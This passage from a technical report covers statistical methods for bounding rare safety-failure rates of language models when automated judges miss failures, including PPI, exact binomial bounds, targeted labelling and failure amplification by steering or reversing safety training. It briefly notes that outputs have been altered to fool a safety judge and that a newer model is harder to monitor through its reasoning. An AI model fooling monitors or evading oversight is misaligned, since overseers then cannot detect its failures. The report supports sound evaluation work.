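*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) also found that judges' safety ratings are sensitive to artifacts, superficial features of an answer that shouldn't affect its rating. Choosing a panel of judges with these weaknesses in mind made the results more reliable but didn't remove the sensitivity. Larger models and judges that agreed more often with humans weren't necessarily more robust. An evaluator who picks the judge with the highest agreement may therefore get one whose ratings change easily with tone or format.

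Researchers have sometimes made a judge miss every failure by altering outputs to fool it. Gonzales (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI acknowledges this model is harder to monitor through its written reasoning.

### A rare problem in deployed use

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. These are rates of a situation the model must handle well, not of failures, but OpenAI has the same difficulty measuring them.

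OpenAI says in a footnote that its system must accept some false positives to achieve useful recall, as in screening for a rare disease. It doesn't publish the detector's precision or recall, or say whether it adjusted the estimates for errors. If 0.05% is the raw flag rate, the true rate is 0.05% × precision/recall. With a precision of 50% and a recall of 90%, the true rate would be about 0.03%. With a precision of 80% and a recall of 25%, it would be 0.16%. The false-alarm rate can't be above 0.05% if the detector does better than chance, but the low flag rate doesn't limit the share of cases missed.

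False alarms can affect the figure for users more, because each user may send many messages. Suppose a typical user sends 100 messages a week and the detector wrongly flags one message in 100,000. If one flag is enough to count a user, about 0.1% of users would be counted by mistake, which is two-thirds of the published figure. OpenAI doesn't explain how it gets from flagged messages to a figure for users, so the real effect could be much smaller.

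In the clinical validation, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 model responses in serious mental health situations and judged whether each was desirable, agreeing with one another 71–77% of the time. They found 39–52% fewer undesirable responses from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o, which is good evidence that the newer model responds better in the conversations they saw. These ratings don't measure how many similar conversations the detector missed, because the clinicians didn't search unflagged traffic.

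OpenAI also estimates that an update reduced undesirable responses about self-harm and suicide by 65% in production. Missed failures distort a relative change like this less than they distort the prevalence figures. If the measurement catches the same share of undesirable responses before and after the update and raises no false alarms, that share cancels out. But OpenAI uses the same written definitions to train the model and to track its performance. If those definitions leave out an indirect way of expressing suicidal thoughts, the model may not improve on it, and the measurement won't count its poor responses.

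## Bounds when the human sample contains few or no failures

If a model fails 0.1% of the time, a random sample of 300 outputs has a 74% chance of containing no failures. The usual intervals are unreliable on such a sample, so an evaluator who needs an upper bound has to use another method. The judge can help with part of the bound, but people still have to read thousands of outputs that the judge didn't flag.

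### What the usual methods give

In a clean sample, every human label is 0, so the estimated covariance between the labels and the verdicts is zero. PPI++ then sets the judge's weight to zero and estimates a failure rate of 0%. The estimated variance is also zero, so the 95% interval contains only 0. Because 74% of samples are clean, the interval contains the true rate in at most 26% of samples.

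The table shows one such sample. The judge has 80% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. It flagged four of the 300 labelled outputs and 1.08% of another 100,000.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone, normal approximation | 0% | 0% to 0% |
| PPI++ | 0% | 0% to 0% |
| Plain PPI | −0.25% | −1.6% to 1.0% |
| Rogan–Gladen | undefined | undefined |

When the human sample contains no failures, the plain PPI estimate is the judge's flag rate on the unlabeled outputs minus its flag rate on the human-labeled ones. Here the judge flags 1.08% of the unlabeled outputs and four of the 300 labeled ones (1.33%), so the estimate is −0.25%. The estimate is negative whenever the judge flags four or more labeled outputs, which happens in about 35% of samples without failures. In about 5% of them, the judge flags no labeled outputs. Plain PPI then estimates the judge's error as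 zero, with no uncertainty, and gives an interval of 1.02% to 1.14%, about ten times the true rate.

Without any labelled failures, the judge's estimated recall is zero divided by zero. The certification test from Feng and colleagues is undefined for the same reason. The small-sample adjustment from Lee and colleagues would give a recall of 50%, but that number comes entirely from the adjustment.

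Methods for stabilising PPI with few labels don't solve this problem. Arawjo shrinks the judge's weight using the bootstrap, which resamples the labelled set, but if that set contains no failures, neither will any resample. His software reports no statistics with fewer than 15 human labels, but at a failure rate of 0.1% even a set of 300 usually contains no failures. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, found that their variance estimate was sometimes too small and added a correction based on squared prediction errors, but that correction is also zero if the judge is right on every labelled output.

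The normal approximation remains poor when the sample contains a few failures. With 3,000 labels and a true failure rate of 0.1%, the human-only 95% interval contains the true rate only about 80% of the time, and when it misses, it is nearly always too low. Coverage reaches about 93% with 30,000 labels, which contain about 30 failures on average.

### What a clean sample shows

A clean sample still rules out high failure rates. If the true rate is U, the chance that n random outputs contain no failures is (1−U)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for U gives the 95% upper bound:

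U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation is called the rule of three. If 300 labels show no failures, the bound is 0.99%, and 2,995 such labels are needed to bring the bound below 0.1%.

Medical researchers have long had the same problem with complications that haven't yet occurred. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the warning that zero events do not mean zero risk. It also cites advice from emergency medicine to use exact binomial intervals when events are rare. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, defines an exact interval as one that has at least its stated coverage for every possible true value. Such an interval is therefore valid even when the sample is small.

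The same calculation works when the sample contains failures. The table gives how many random labels are needed to keep the 95% bound below 0.1%, and the chance that a model with a lower failure rate passes.

| Failures allowed | Labels needed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.05% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 31% | 92% |
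| 2 | about 6,290 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | about 7,750 | 46% | 99% |

A model whose true failure rate is half the limit will usually fail the test with the smallest sample. The evaluator has to choose a row of the table before labelling. Suppose someone labels 2,995 outputs, finds one failure and then extends the sample to 4,742 in the hope of finding no more. A model with a true failure rate of exactly 0.1% would pass this two-stage test 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

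### A bound in two parts

To use the judge, the evaluator can split the failure rate into the failures the judge flagged and the failures it missed:

θ = q × precision + (1−q) × u,

where u is the failure rate among unflagged outputs. Three quantities are unknown, and each is a simple proportion that the evaluator can bound with an exact binomial interval:

- the flag rate q, from the judge's verdicts on a large random sample
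- the precision, from human labels on a random sample of flagged outputs
- u, from human labels on a random sample of unflagged outputs.

The evaluator divides the allowed 5% error among the three bounds. The chance that at least one of them is wrong is at most the sum of their error rates, so putting all three upper bounds into the formula gives a valid 95% bound on θ. This requires the bound on precision to be at least as high as the bound on u, which is almost always the case. The method makes no assumption about the judge's recall or false-alarm rate, and it works when a sample contains no failures.

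Suppose the judge marks a million outputs and flags 1,000 of them. Reviewers label 200 flagged outputs and find 40 failures, then label 5,000 unflagged outputs and find none. The evaluator allows a 0.5% chance of error in the bound for the flag rate, 0.5% for precision and 4% for the failure rate among unflagged outputs.

| Quantity | Estimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 0.100% | 0.108% |
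| Precision | 20% | 28.2% |
| Flagged failures, as a share of all outputs | 0.020% | 0.031% |
| Failure rate among unflagged outputs | 0% | 0.064% |
| Total failure rate | 0.020% | 0.095% |

About two-thirds of the bound comes from outputs in which nobody found a failure. Labelling all 1,000 flagged outputs would tighten the smaller part of the bound but leave the larger part, 0.064%, unchanged.

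The reviewers have to sample flagged outputs separately because a random sample of 5,200 would include only about five of them. How best to divide labels between flagged and unflagged outputs is a separate problem.

### Why the unflagged outputs need so many labels

Suppose the evaluator knows for certain that the flagged outputs contain no failures. If the judge flags 1% of outputs, showing that θ is below 0.1% still takes 2,965 clean labels from the unflagged group. That is only 30 fewer than with no judge, because the evaluator skips just the 1% of outputs that the judge flagged.

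A better formula can't replace a large sample of human labels on unflagged outputs. Suppose one model has no unflagged failures, while another has them in just over 0.1% of its outputs. The judge's verdicts can look exactly the same for both models, no matter how many outputs it judges, so only human labels on unflagged outputs can distinguish them. A sample of 2,000 such labels from the second model will contain no failures about 13% of the time. Any method that reported a bound below 0.1% after such a sample would be wrong about 13% of the time for that model.

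If the judge's recall were known to be at least 50%, the total failure rate could be at most twice the rate of flagged failures. In the worked example, the 200 flagged labels alone would then give a bound of about 0.06%. But few evaluators know a judge's recall on natural failures well enough to assume this.

The judge improves the chance of getting a low bound. In a random sample, every failure raises the bound, including failures the judge would have caught. With the two-part method, the caught failures are in the small flagged group, where their number is easy to estimate, and only misses can raise the bound for the unflagged group. The next table compares 5,200 random labels with the 200 flagged and 5,000 unflagged labels from the example. In each row the judge flags 0.1% of outputs with 20% precision, and only the number of misses changes.

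| Judge's recall | True failure rate | Chance of a bound below 0.1%, random labels | Chance of a bound below 0.1%, two-part method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.02% | 72% | 93% |
| 80% | 0.025% | 63% | 73% |
| 50% | 0.04% | 38% | 34% |
| 20% | 0.1% | 3% | 2% |

The judge helps noticeably if it misses few failures. At 50% recall it is slightly harmful, because the evaluator uses some of the allowed error and some of the labels on the flagged group, but too many failures remain in the unflagged group.

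The judge is much more useful for showing that a model fails too often. Flagged failures alone give a lower bound on θ, because any failures the judge misses can only make θ larger. In the example, the 95% lower bound on the rate of flagged failures is about 0.014%, so 200 human labels are enough to show that the model exceeds a limit of 0.01%. A random sample of 200 outputs would probably contain no failures and so give a lower bound of zero.

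### Elusion tests in legal document review

Lawyers face a similar problem when they use a classifier to find documents relevant to a lawsuit. The classifier rejects most of a large collection, and the lawyers need to know how much relevant material they would miss by not reading the rejected documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines elusion as the proportion of unreviewed documents that are relevant. An elusion test estimates this proportion from a random sample of the unreviewed documents, just as the two-part bound estimates u from unflagged outputs.

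Some early reviews used samples of 2,399 documents, enough to estimate elusion with a 2% margin of error at 95% confidence. The number became so familiar that people built it into a rule for deciding when to stop reviewing. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises vendors for quoting such margins, since "±2% at a 95% confidence level" means only that someone drew a random sample of about 2,400 documents.

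A margin of two percentage points is far too wide when relevant documents are rare. In a collection with a million unreviewed documents, it amounts to 20,000 documents. If the sample contains no relevant documents, the rule of three gives a tighter upper bound of 0.125%, but that still allows for about 1,250 missed documents. If the review had found 1,000 relevant documents, its recall could be as low as 44%.

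Low elusion is therefore weak evidence of high recall. As Webber explains, calculating recall requires the total number of relevant documents, including those the review missed. In the worked example, the 5,000 clean labels show that the judge's misses are rare among all outputs, but those misses could still outnumber the failures it caught by about three to one. An evaluator can defend the claim that the model fails less than 0.1% of the time, but not that the judge catches most failures.

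### Bounds based on betting

The original PPI paper includes intervals that are valid at any sample size. Angelopoulos and colleagues divide the allowed error between two bounds, one on the judge's flag rate and one on the average of Y − J, and add the results. They use a method from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, which assumes only that the observations form a random sample and lie within a known range, here −1 to 1 for Y − J.

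The method treats each possible failure rate m as a claim to bet against. In the simplest case, with human labels alone, the evaluator starts with one unit of money and multiplies it after each label by

1 − s(Y − m),

where s is the size of the bet. A clean output increases the money slightly, by a factor of 1 + sm, and a failure reduces it. If the true failure rate is m or higher, these bets don't make money on average, and the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. A total of 20 is therefore strong enough evidence to rule out m, and the upper bound is the lowest value above which every m has been ruled out.

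With the largest possible bet, s = 1/(1−m), the method needs 2,995 clean labels to rule out a failure rate of 0.1%, the same as the exact binomial bound. But a single failure then reduces the money to zero permanently. With a bet half as large, the method needs about 6,000 clean labels, and a failure only halves the money.

Angelopoulos and colleagues limit their bets in this way and also split the allowed error between the upper and lower ends of the interval. Their algorithm requires about 7,400 labels to show that misses exceed false alarms by less than 0.1 percentage points, even if the judge and the human agree on every label. False alarms increase the number of labels required. With the judge that has 80% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, getting the upper end of the interval within 0.1 points of the estimate takes roughly 70,000 labels. The guarantee is valid, but at low failure rates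 the evaluator would do better with the two-part bound or with no judge.

### Prediction-powered e-values

*Prediction-Powered E-Values* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) combines betting with the judge's predictions more directly. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true, so a large value is evidence against the hypothesis. The gambler's money in the previous example is an e-value for the hypothesis that the failure rate is at least m.

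For each output, a human provides a label with probability π. Write e(Y) for the factor by which the money would change if the label were known. If there is no human label, the evaluator multiplies by e(J), using the judge's verdict instead. If there is one, the factor is

[ e(Y) − (1−π) e(J) ] / π.

Averaged over the random choice of which outputs to label, the result equals e(Y), so the judge's errors cancel just as they do in PPI. The factor must never be negative, however, which requires

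π ≥ 1 − a/b,

where a and b are the smallest and largest values that e(Y) can take. If people label only 1% of outputs, a and b must be within 1% of each other, so the evaluator can make only very small bets.

At low failure rates, this limit removes the apparent advantage of having many more verdicts. For the upper bound, the largest allowed bet is almost exactly π. Each clean, unflagged output then multiplies the money by about 1 + πm, whether or not a human labels it. With π = 1%, the evaluator has a hundred times as many outputs as labels, but each bet is a hundred times smaller. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% therefore takes about 300,000 clean, unflagged outputs, of which people label about 3,000, the same number of labels as before. At the largest allowed bet, a single labelled miss would reduce the money to zero.

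Each failure the judge catches reduces the money by only about 1%, much less than a failure it misses. The judge therefore helps in much the same way as in the two-part bound, where it keeps the failures it detects from greatly loosening the bound but provides no evidence about those it misses.

Csillag and colleagues tested the method by estimating how common diabetes is from survey answers, with medical labels for 1% of respondents. Their interval was narrower than one from the labelled respondents alone or from ordinary PPI, partly because the method can keep improving its predictions as labels arrive. But diabetes is common, and their rule for limiting bets is poorly suited to rare failures. The rule also allows for bets in the other direction, where one failure is very strong evidence against a very low rate, so b becomes very large and the permitted bets become tiny. At a failure rate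 of 0.1%, the unchanged rule would require about 3 million clean human labels. An evaluator who needs only an upper bound should therefore bet in only one direction.

The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't prove a useful general result about the width of their intervals. *Extending Prediction-Powered Inference through Conformal Prediction* (2025) builds similar e-values from sets of plausible labels instead of single predictions. The method performed about as well as existing ones in a test that estimated how common phishing attacks were. It keeps most of the power of fully labelled data only if the sets are small and rarely wrong, and a judge that misses many failures doesn't provide such sets.

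The main advantage of e-values is that the evaluator can check the result after every label and stop at any time. Someone who finds a failure after 2,995 labels can keep labeling, whereas extending a fixed binomial test in the same way raised the error rate to 7.6%. This is useful when an evaluator labels outputs in batches and doesn't know how many failures will turn up.

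## Choosing which outputs humans should label

In the two-part bound, reviewers labelled one in five of the flagged outputs and one in 200 of the rest. An evaluator can also use unequal labelling to estimate the failure rate itself. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a judge with 80% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate gives a label-saving factor of only 1.06 if every output is equally likely to be labelled. Dividing the same number of labels well between flagged and unflagged outputs raises the factor to about 3.5.

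### Weighting each label

Unequal labelling doesn't bias the estimate if the evaluator knows each output's chance of being labelled. A labelled output that had a one-in-five chance of being chosen counts as five outputs. In the two-part example, reviewers found 40 failures among the flagged outputs, which represent 200 failures in a million outputs, or 0.020%.

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combine these weights with predictions. Let M be the number of outputs the judge has marked, f a prediction of the human label for each output, and π the chance that a human labels it. Let D be 1 if a human does label it and 0 if not. The estimate is

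θ̂ = (1/M) × the sum, over all M outputs, of f + (D/π)(Y − f).

D equals 1 with probability π, so D/π averages 1 for every output. Each term therefore averages f + (Y − f) = Y, and the estimate is unbiased however bad the predictions are. If π is the same for all outputs and f is the judge's verdict, the method is essentially plain PPI.

The labeling probabilities π affect the variance. When M is very large, the variance is approximately the average of (Y − f)²/π, divided by M. Zrnic and Candès show that the best π is proportional to the typical size of the prediction error, √E[(Y − f)² | output], so humans should label fewer of the outputs that the judge predicts well.

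### Dividing labels between groups

The same rule has a simple form when the judge sorts outputs into groups, such as flagged and unflagged. Suppose group h makes up a share W_h of all outputs, its labels have standard deviation S_h, and reviewers label n_h of its outputs at random. The evaluator estimates the overall failure rate by multiplying each group's observed failure rate by W_h and adding the results. The variance of this estimate is the sum of W_h²S_h²/n_h over the groups.

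One extra label in a group reduces the variance by about W_h²S_h²/n_h². At the best allocation this reduction is the same in every group, since otherwise moving a label from one group to another would help. It follows that

n_h is proportional to W_h × S_h,

the group's size times its standard deviation. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. With n labels in total, the variance is then (sum of W_h S_h)²/n.

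For a yes-or-no label, S_h is √(p(1−p)), where p is the group's failure rate. The table applies the rule to the judge with 80% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, at a failure rate of 0.1%.

| Group | Share of outputs | Failure rate | Standard deviation | Share × standard deviation | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1.08% | 7.4% | 0.262 | 0.0028 | 17% |
| Unflagged | 98.92% | 0.020% | 0.014 | 0.0141 | 83% |

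The second-to-last column adds up to 0.0169, so the variance is 0.000285/n. Using human labels alone gives a variance of 0.000999/n, 3.5 times as much. A flagged output is about 18 times as likely to get a label as an unflagged one, but most labels go to the unflagged group because it is so large.

Substituting the judge's error rates gives a general formula for the best allocation:

τ = 1 / ( √(ra) + √((1−r)(1−a)) )².

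The failure rate θ cancels out, so if recall and the false-alarm rate stay fixed, choosing which outputs to label gives this judge a factor of 3.5 whether 10% of outputs are failures or 0.01%. Under uniform labelling, the factor falls from 3.3 to 1.006 over the same range, because a random sample contains too few flagged outputs to estimate how many of them are real failures.

Rare failures still take many labels to measure, however. Estimating a rate of 0.1% to within ±10% of its value would take about 110,000 labels instead of 384,000. Even with this allocation, supporting an upper bound of 0.1% still requires labeling roughly 3,000 unflagged outputs and finding no failures.

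### Low recall and graded scores

With a recall of 20% and the same false-alarm rate, the best allocation gives a factor of only 1.14. Most failures are now in the unflagged group, so that allocation puts 95% of the labels there, where failures are hardly easier to find than in a random sample.

For any yes-or-no judge that beats chance, no allocation of labels can do better than 1/(1−r), the same ceiling as under uniform labelling. Targeted labelling removes most of the harm from false alarms but none from misses.

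A graded score can do better if it separates the misses from ordinary outputs. For several groups, the formula becomes

τ = 1 / ( the sum, over all scores, of √(share of failures with that score × share of non-failures with that score) )².

The judge described earlier sorted a million outputs into high, middle and low groups, which contained 500, 400 and 100 failures. Under uniform labelling, its three scores were barely more useful than a flag on the high group, but under targeted labelling they are much more useful.

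| How the evaluator uses the score | Factor, uniform labelling | Factor, best allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Flag the high group only | 1.71 | 2.0 |
| Flag the high and middle groups | 1.08 | 6.0 |
| Use all three groups | 1.76 | 6.8 |

A threshold that is far too lenient for PPI therefore works well for choosing labels. The middle group contains 400 of the 500 failures that flagging only the high group would miss, and reviewers can find them by reading extra outputs from a small part of the data. If those 400 failures had received the same scores as ordinary outputs, the factor would have stayed at 2.0, because splitting a group helps only if the failure rate differs between the parts.

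### Wrong guesses about the groups

The best allocation depends on failure rates that the evaluator doesn't know, and a wrong guess can make the estimate worse than it would be without the judge. The next table shows the factor for different shares of the labels going to flagged outputs, again with a failure rate of 0.1% and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Share of labels on flagged outputs | Recall 80% | Recall 20% |
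|---|---|---|
| About 1% (in proportion to group size) | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 2.7 | 1.14 |
| 17% | 3.5 | 1.04 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 0.63 |
| 80% | 1.0 | 0.25 |

Targeted labelling beats human labels alone only when the share of labels used on outputs the judge flags is between the judge's false-alarm rate and its recall. For example, using half the labels on flagged outputs is a good choice if the judge catches 80% of failures, but a bad one if it catches 20%.

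An overconfident judge can easily lead to a bad choice of outputs to label. Suppose the judge gives every unflagged output a one-in-a-million chance of failure, and the evaluator relies on that figure. With 80% recall, the rule would put 74% of the labels on flagged outputs, and the factor would fall from 3.5 to 1.3. With 20% recall, it would put 59% of the labels there, and the factor would be about 0.5, equivalent to losing half the labels.

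A pilot sample may not reveal the mistake. If the judge's recall is 80%, a pilot sample of 1,000 unflagged outputs contains no missed failures about 82% of the time. The estimated standard deviation for the unflagged group is then zero, and the rule would assign that group no further labels.

The estimate also becomes erratic when some outputs have a very small chance of being labelled. Suppose the judge grades a million outputs, the true failure rate is 0.1%, and each unflagged output has a 0.1% chance of being labelled. Each miss a reviewer finds then counts as 1,000 failures and adds 0.1 percentage points to the estimate. The estimate is right on average but almost never close to 0.1%, because about 82% of samples contain no labelled miss and give an estimate near 0.08%, while the rest give 0.18% or more.

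Even the best allocation only partly protects against this. With 10,000 labels, about 8,330 go to unflagged outputs. Reviewers will find an average of 1.7 misses among them, and about 19% of the time they will find none. When they find none, the usual normal interval is narrow and generally lies below the true rate. An evaluator who needs a defensible upper limit should use the two-part bound with the same sample.

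The simplest precaution is to reserve most of the labels for a random sample of all outputs. If 80% of the labels go to this sample and 20% go to flagged outputs, the factor is still about 3.5 when the judge's recall is 80%, and about 1.0 when it is 20%. This fixed split loses almost nothing when the judge is good and doesn't require estimating any group's failure rate.

### Stratified PPI

Researchers have developed targeted labelling mainly for outcomes much more common than safety failures. In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) divide outputs into groups before anyone labels them and apply PPI++ within each group, using a different weight λ for each. They then combine the estimates according to group size.

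They prove that if each group receives labels in proportion to its size and the weight λ is the same in every group, the large-sample variance is never higher than that of PPI++. The two variances are equal only if all groups have the same average human label and the same average prediction. The best allocation follows the rule above, but uses the standard deviation of Y − λf instead of that of Y. If a yes-or-no verdict defines the groups, f is constant within each group, so the correction disappears and the method reduces to averaging human labels by group.

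Since the best allocation is unknown, Fisch and colleagues estimate it from the judge's stated confidence. Poorly calibrated confidence can widen the intervals, but they remain valid in large samples. The researchers tested the method with ten groups on three datasets that already had human labels, repeating each experiment 1,000 times.

On Seahorse, a set of 2,727 machine-written summaries, 300 human labels with the confidence-based allocation gave an interval about as narrow as 600 labels without a judge. In another comparison on the same data, the interval narrowed by 20%, equivalent to having about 1.6 times as many labels, compared with 10% for PPI++. On a question-answering test, PPI++ narrowed the interval by 20% and grouping narrowed it by 30%, equivalent to about 1.6 and 2.0 times as many labels. The guarantee is asymptotic, and Fisch and colleagues advise using other methods when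 performance in small samples is particularly important.

### Active inference

Active inference gives each output its own chance of being labelled instead of dividing outputs into a few groups. Zrnic and Candès tested it on surveys, census records and protein structures. To estimate how many Americans approved of Joe Biden's messaging after the 2020 election, active inference needed over 85% fewer labels than a survey without predictions, but only about 25% fewer than PPI with uniform sampling, so most of the reduction came from the predictions. Choosing which records to label mattered more for estimating the relationship between age and income in census data, where active inference needed over 60% fewer labels than uniform sampling.

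Their usual rule for yes-or-no labels would work badly for rare failures. It predicts the more likely label and has humans label each output with probability proportional to 2 × min(p, 1−p), where p is the estimated probability that Y = 1. When failures are rare, p is below one half for almost every output, so the rule predicts "not a failure" and the labelling probability is proportional to p, whereas the best choice for that prediction is proportional to √p. In the running example, using p puts 80% of the labels on flagged outputs. At that share the factor is 1.0, so the entire benefit disappears even though the estimated probabilities are correct.

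Zrnic and Candès mix their rule with uniform sampling so that no output has a very small chance of being labeled. An equal mixture, their default when labels arrive in sequence, would bring the factor in this example back to about 2.8. They also propose updating the predictions as labels arrive. When the initial model was trained on only ten survey responses, active inference without updates could do worse than uniform sampling, but with regular updates it needed 30–35% fewer labels than uniform sampling.

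*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) uses data to choose the mixture of active and uniform sampling. The method estimates the size of the prediction errors, allows for limited error in those estimates, and picks the mixture with the smallest worst-case variance. On the election survey with a poorly trained predictor, active sampling did worse than uniform sampling, and the robust version beat both. In theory, the robust version is never worse than either if the sample is large and the evaluator can estimate the best mixture accurately. For rare failures, that estimate would depend on the handful of misses found so far.

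In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) replaced the fixed rule with a smooth labelling policy fitted to minimize the variance. They describe the earlier method as brittle when the uncertainty estimates are noisy. Their tests covered medical images, social science and proteins.

### A test on language-model evaluations

In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how much each part of such a method contributes. They used three datasets of human preferences between model replies, and human judgments of whether the evidence cited by 19 question-answering systems supported their answers. Every output already had a human label, so the researchers could hide three-quarters of the labels and compare each estimate with the value calculated from all of them.

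Sorting outputs into ten groups by score and labelling in proportion to group size gave factors of 1.07 to 1.62 on the preference data and roughly 1.5 to 3 for most of the question-answering systems. Shuffling the scores at random eliminated the gain. Adding a PPI-style correction after grouping reduced the squared error by at most about 5%, even with the best possible weights, because the groups already captured most of the information in the score.

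Unequal allocation changed the error much more, in both directions. Allocating by the judge's stated probabilities reduced the error for 13 of the 19 systems, by as much as 49.5%, but increased it by 71.7% for one system. For that system, the judge rated the answers in its highest-scoring group as almost certain to be supported, so the rule cut the group's labels from 25 to five. Human reviewers accepted only 77% of the group's answers. Making the judge's probabilities more extreme increased the error in 26 of 27 settings.

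Using a paid pilot to learn how to allocate human labels helped in some cases. Compared with using scores alone, a cautious version of this approach reduced the average error for 17 of the 19 systems but for only one of eight preference settings. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88–94% of the time.

Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling within score groups, which is sensible for outcomes as common as theirs. But at a failure rate of 0.1%, proportional sampling yields a factor of 1.06 for the judge in the running example, and nearly all the possible gain comes from labelling flagged outputs at a higher rate.

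### Making failures more common before labelling

Targeted labelling selects from outputs the model has already produced. Other methods change the model so that it fails more often, then calculate how often the original would fail. Most of these methods estimate the chance of failure for one fixed prompt, so an evaluator who wants the failure rate on ordinary traffic also has to average over a representative sample of prompts.

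Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling. They create an unsafe version of a model by adding a vector to its internal activations, which they obtain by comparing activations on safe and unsafe examples. They sample replies from this version and multiply each harmful one by

(probability of the reply under the original model) / (probability under the unsafe version).

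If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of a failure. The average is unbiased as long as the unsafe version can produce every reply the original can. On 313 harmful requests and five small open models, the method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it could estimate probabilities around 0.01% from 500 replies. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that searching for a suitable unsafe version may also reveal specific ways the model can fail.

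In these tests, a fixed judge decides which replies are harmful. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests with at least one harmful reply rose from 1.6% with one reply per request to 74% with 10,000. A judge that wrongly flagged one in 7,400 replies as harmful, independently and at the same rate for every request, would produce about 74% even if the model never wrote anything harmful.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a method that makes failures common by reversing the effect of a model's safety training. ALE compares the probabilities that the model assigns to each next token, the unit of text a model writes, before and after the training. It then reverses the change, continuing past the original model until failures are frequent. The strength of this reversal is α, where −1 is the trained model and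 0 is the original.

The method next draws unlabelled samples at several strengths α and chooses one strength based on how far the output distribution has moved. It then collects labels only at that strength, for about 1,000 replies. The share of failures gives the failure rate there. The method also calculates how quickly each failure's log-probability changes with α, and the average of these values is the slope of the log failure rate. Extrapolating the log failure rate along a straight line with that slope gives estimates for the original and trained models.

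In one example, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to compare secret passwords without leaking information through timing. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 replies used an insecure comparison, enough to estimate rates that would take hundreds of thousands of samples to measure directly. Of 41 estimates, with true rates as low as a few in 100,000, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct measurement.

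The straight line is an assumption, and for longer pieces of code, one estimate was about eight times too low and another about five times too high. Importance sampling doesn't need this assumption, but when applied to the same amplified replies, it produced one estimate that was about 77 times too low, with a 95% interval that was at least 50 times too low. None of the programs that failed in ordinary use had appeared among the amplified failures, so there was nothing to reweight. Importance sampling over prompts can fail in the same way. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that, for the rarest events, it often finds no prompt that triggers the failure and estimates zero.

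These errors make ALE better suited to checking whether training has greatly reduced a known failure than to certifying that a failure rate is below a limit. ALE also requires token probabilities from both versions of the model, which outside evaluators often can't get for commercial models. Reichherzer and colleagues tested it on only one model, with short coding tasks.

### Why a judge's score can't find its own misses

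Some methods look for rare failures by steering sampling towards outputs with the highest scores. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) keep a fixed number of partly written replies, each with a weight. At intervals, they group the replies by signs that the rare event is approaching, copy those in promising groups and drop some from crowded ones. The copies split the original reply's weight, so the estimate is unbiased however the replies are grouped.

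The method estimates how often a score, usually from an automated evaluator, exceeds some threshold. Its estimate of this flag rate q is unbiased, but q leaves out every failure the judge misses.

*SCARCE* breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones, each defined by a higher score for closeness to known failures, and multiplies their probabilities. It then corrects the result by multiplying it by precision/recall, both measured on labelled data, to get a failure rate. This correction is right only if the evaluator knows recall on natural failures. Assuming 80% recall when the true figure is 40% would halve the reported failure rate. The method also needs failures to lie close together in the model's internal representation, so a new kind of failure may receive a low score.

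Having people label the final sample removes the judge's errors on those outputs. Human reviewers could label about 1,000 amplified replies and count the failures a judge would have passed, but only if the sample contains such failures. If a judge misses harassment in a language other than English, and developers use its verdicts to build or select the unsafe version of a model, that version may produce much more harassment in English and hardly any in the other language.

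Finding the misses more efficiently requires information that the judge's score doesn't contain, such as user reports or a second judge with different weaknesses. Suppose a second judge flags half the failures the first judge misses, along with about 1% of harmless outputs. In the running example, treating its extra flags as a third group would raise the best factor from 3.5 to about 5.3. If the second judge misses the same failures as the first, the factor stays at about 3.5.

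## What the guarantee assumes about samples, labels and judges

Prediction-powered inference gives a valid estimate with any judge, but it relies on the labelled set to measure the judge's average error. The correction will be wrong, and more judge verdicts won't fix it, if that set is unrepresentative, if the human labels are wrong, or if someone has already used the labels to tune the judge.

### Checking only the flagged outputs

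Medical researchers have studied this sampling mistake for decades and call the resulting error verification bias. Doctors usually give the definitive test for a disease only to patients whose screening test was abnormal, so researchers know little about patients whose disease the screening test missed. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate the bias with 500 patients scanned for cancer.

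| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

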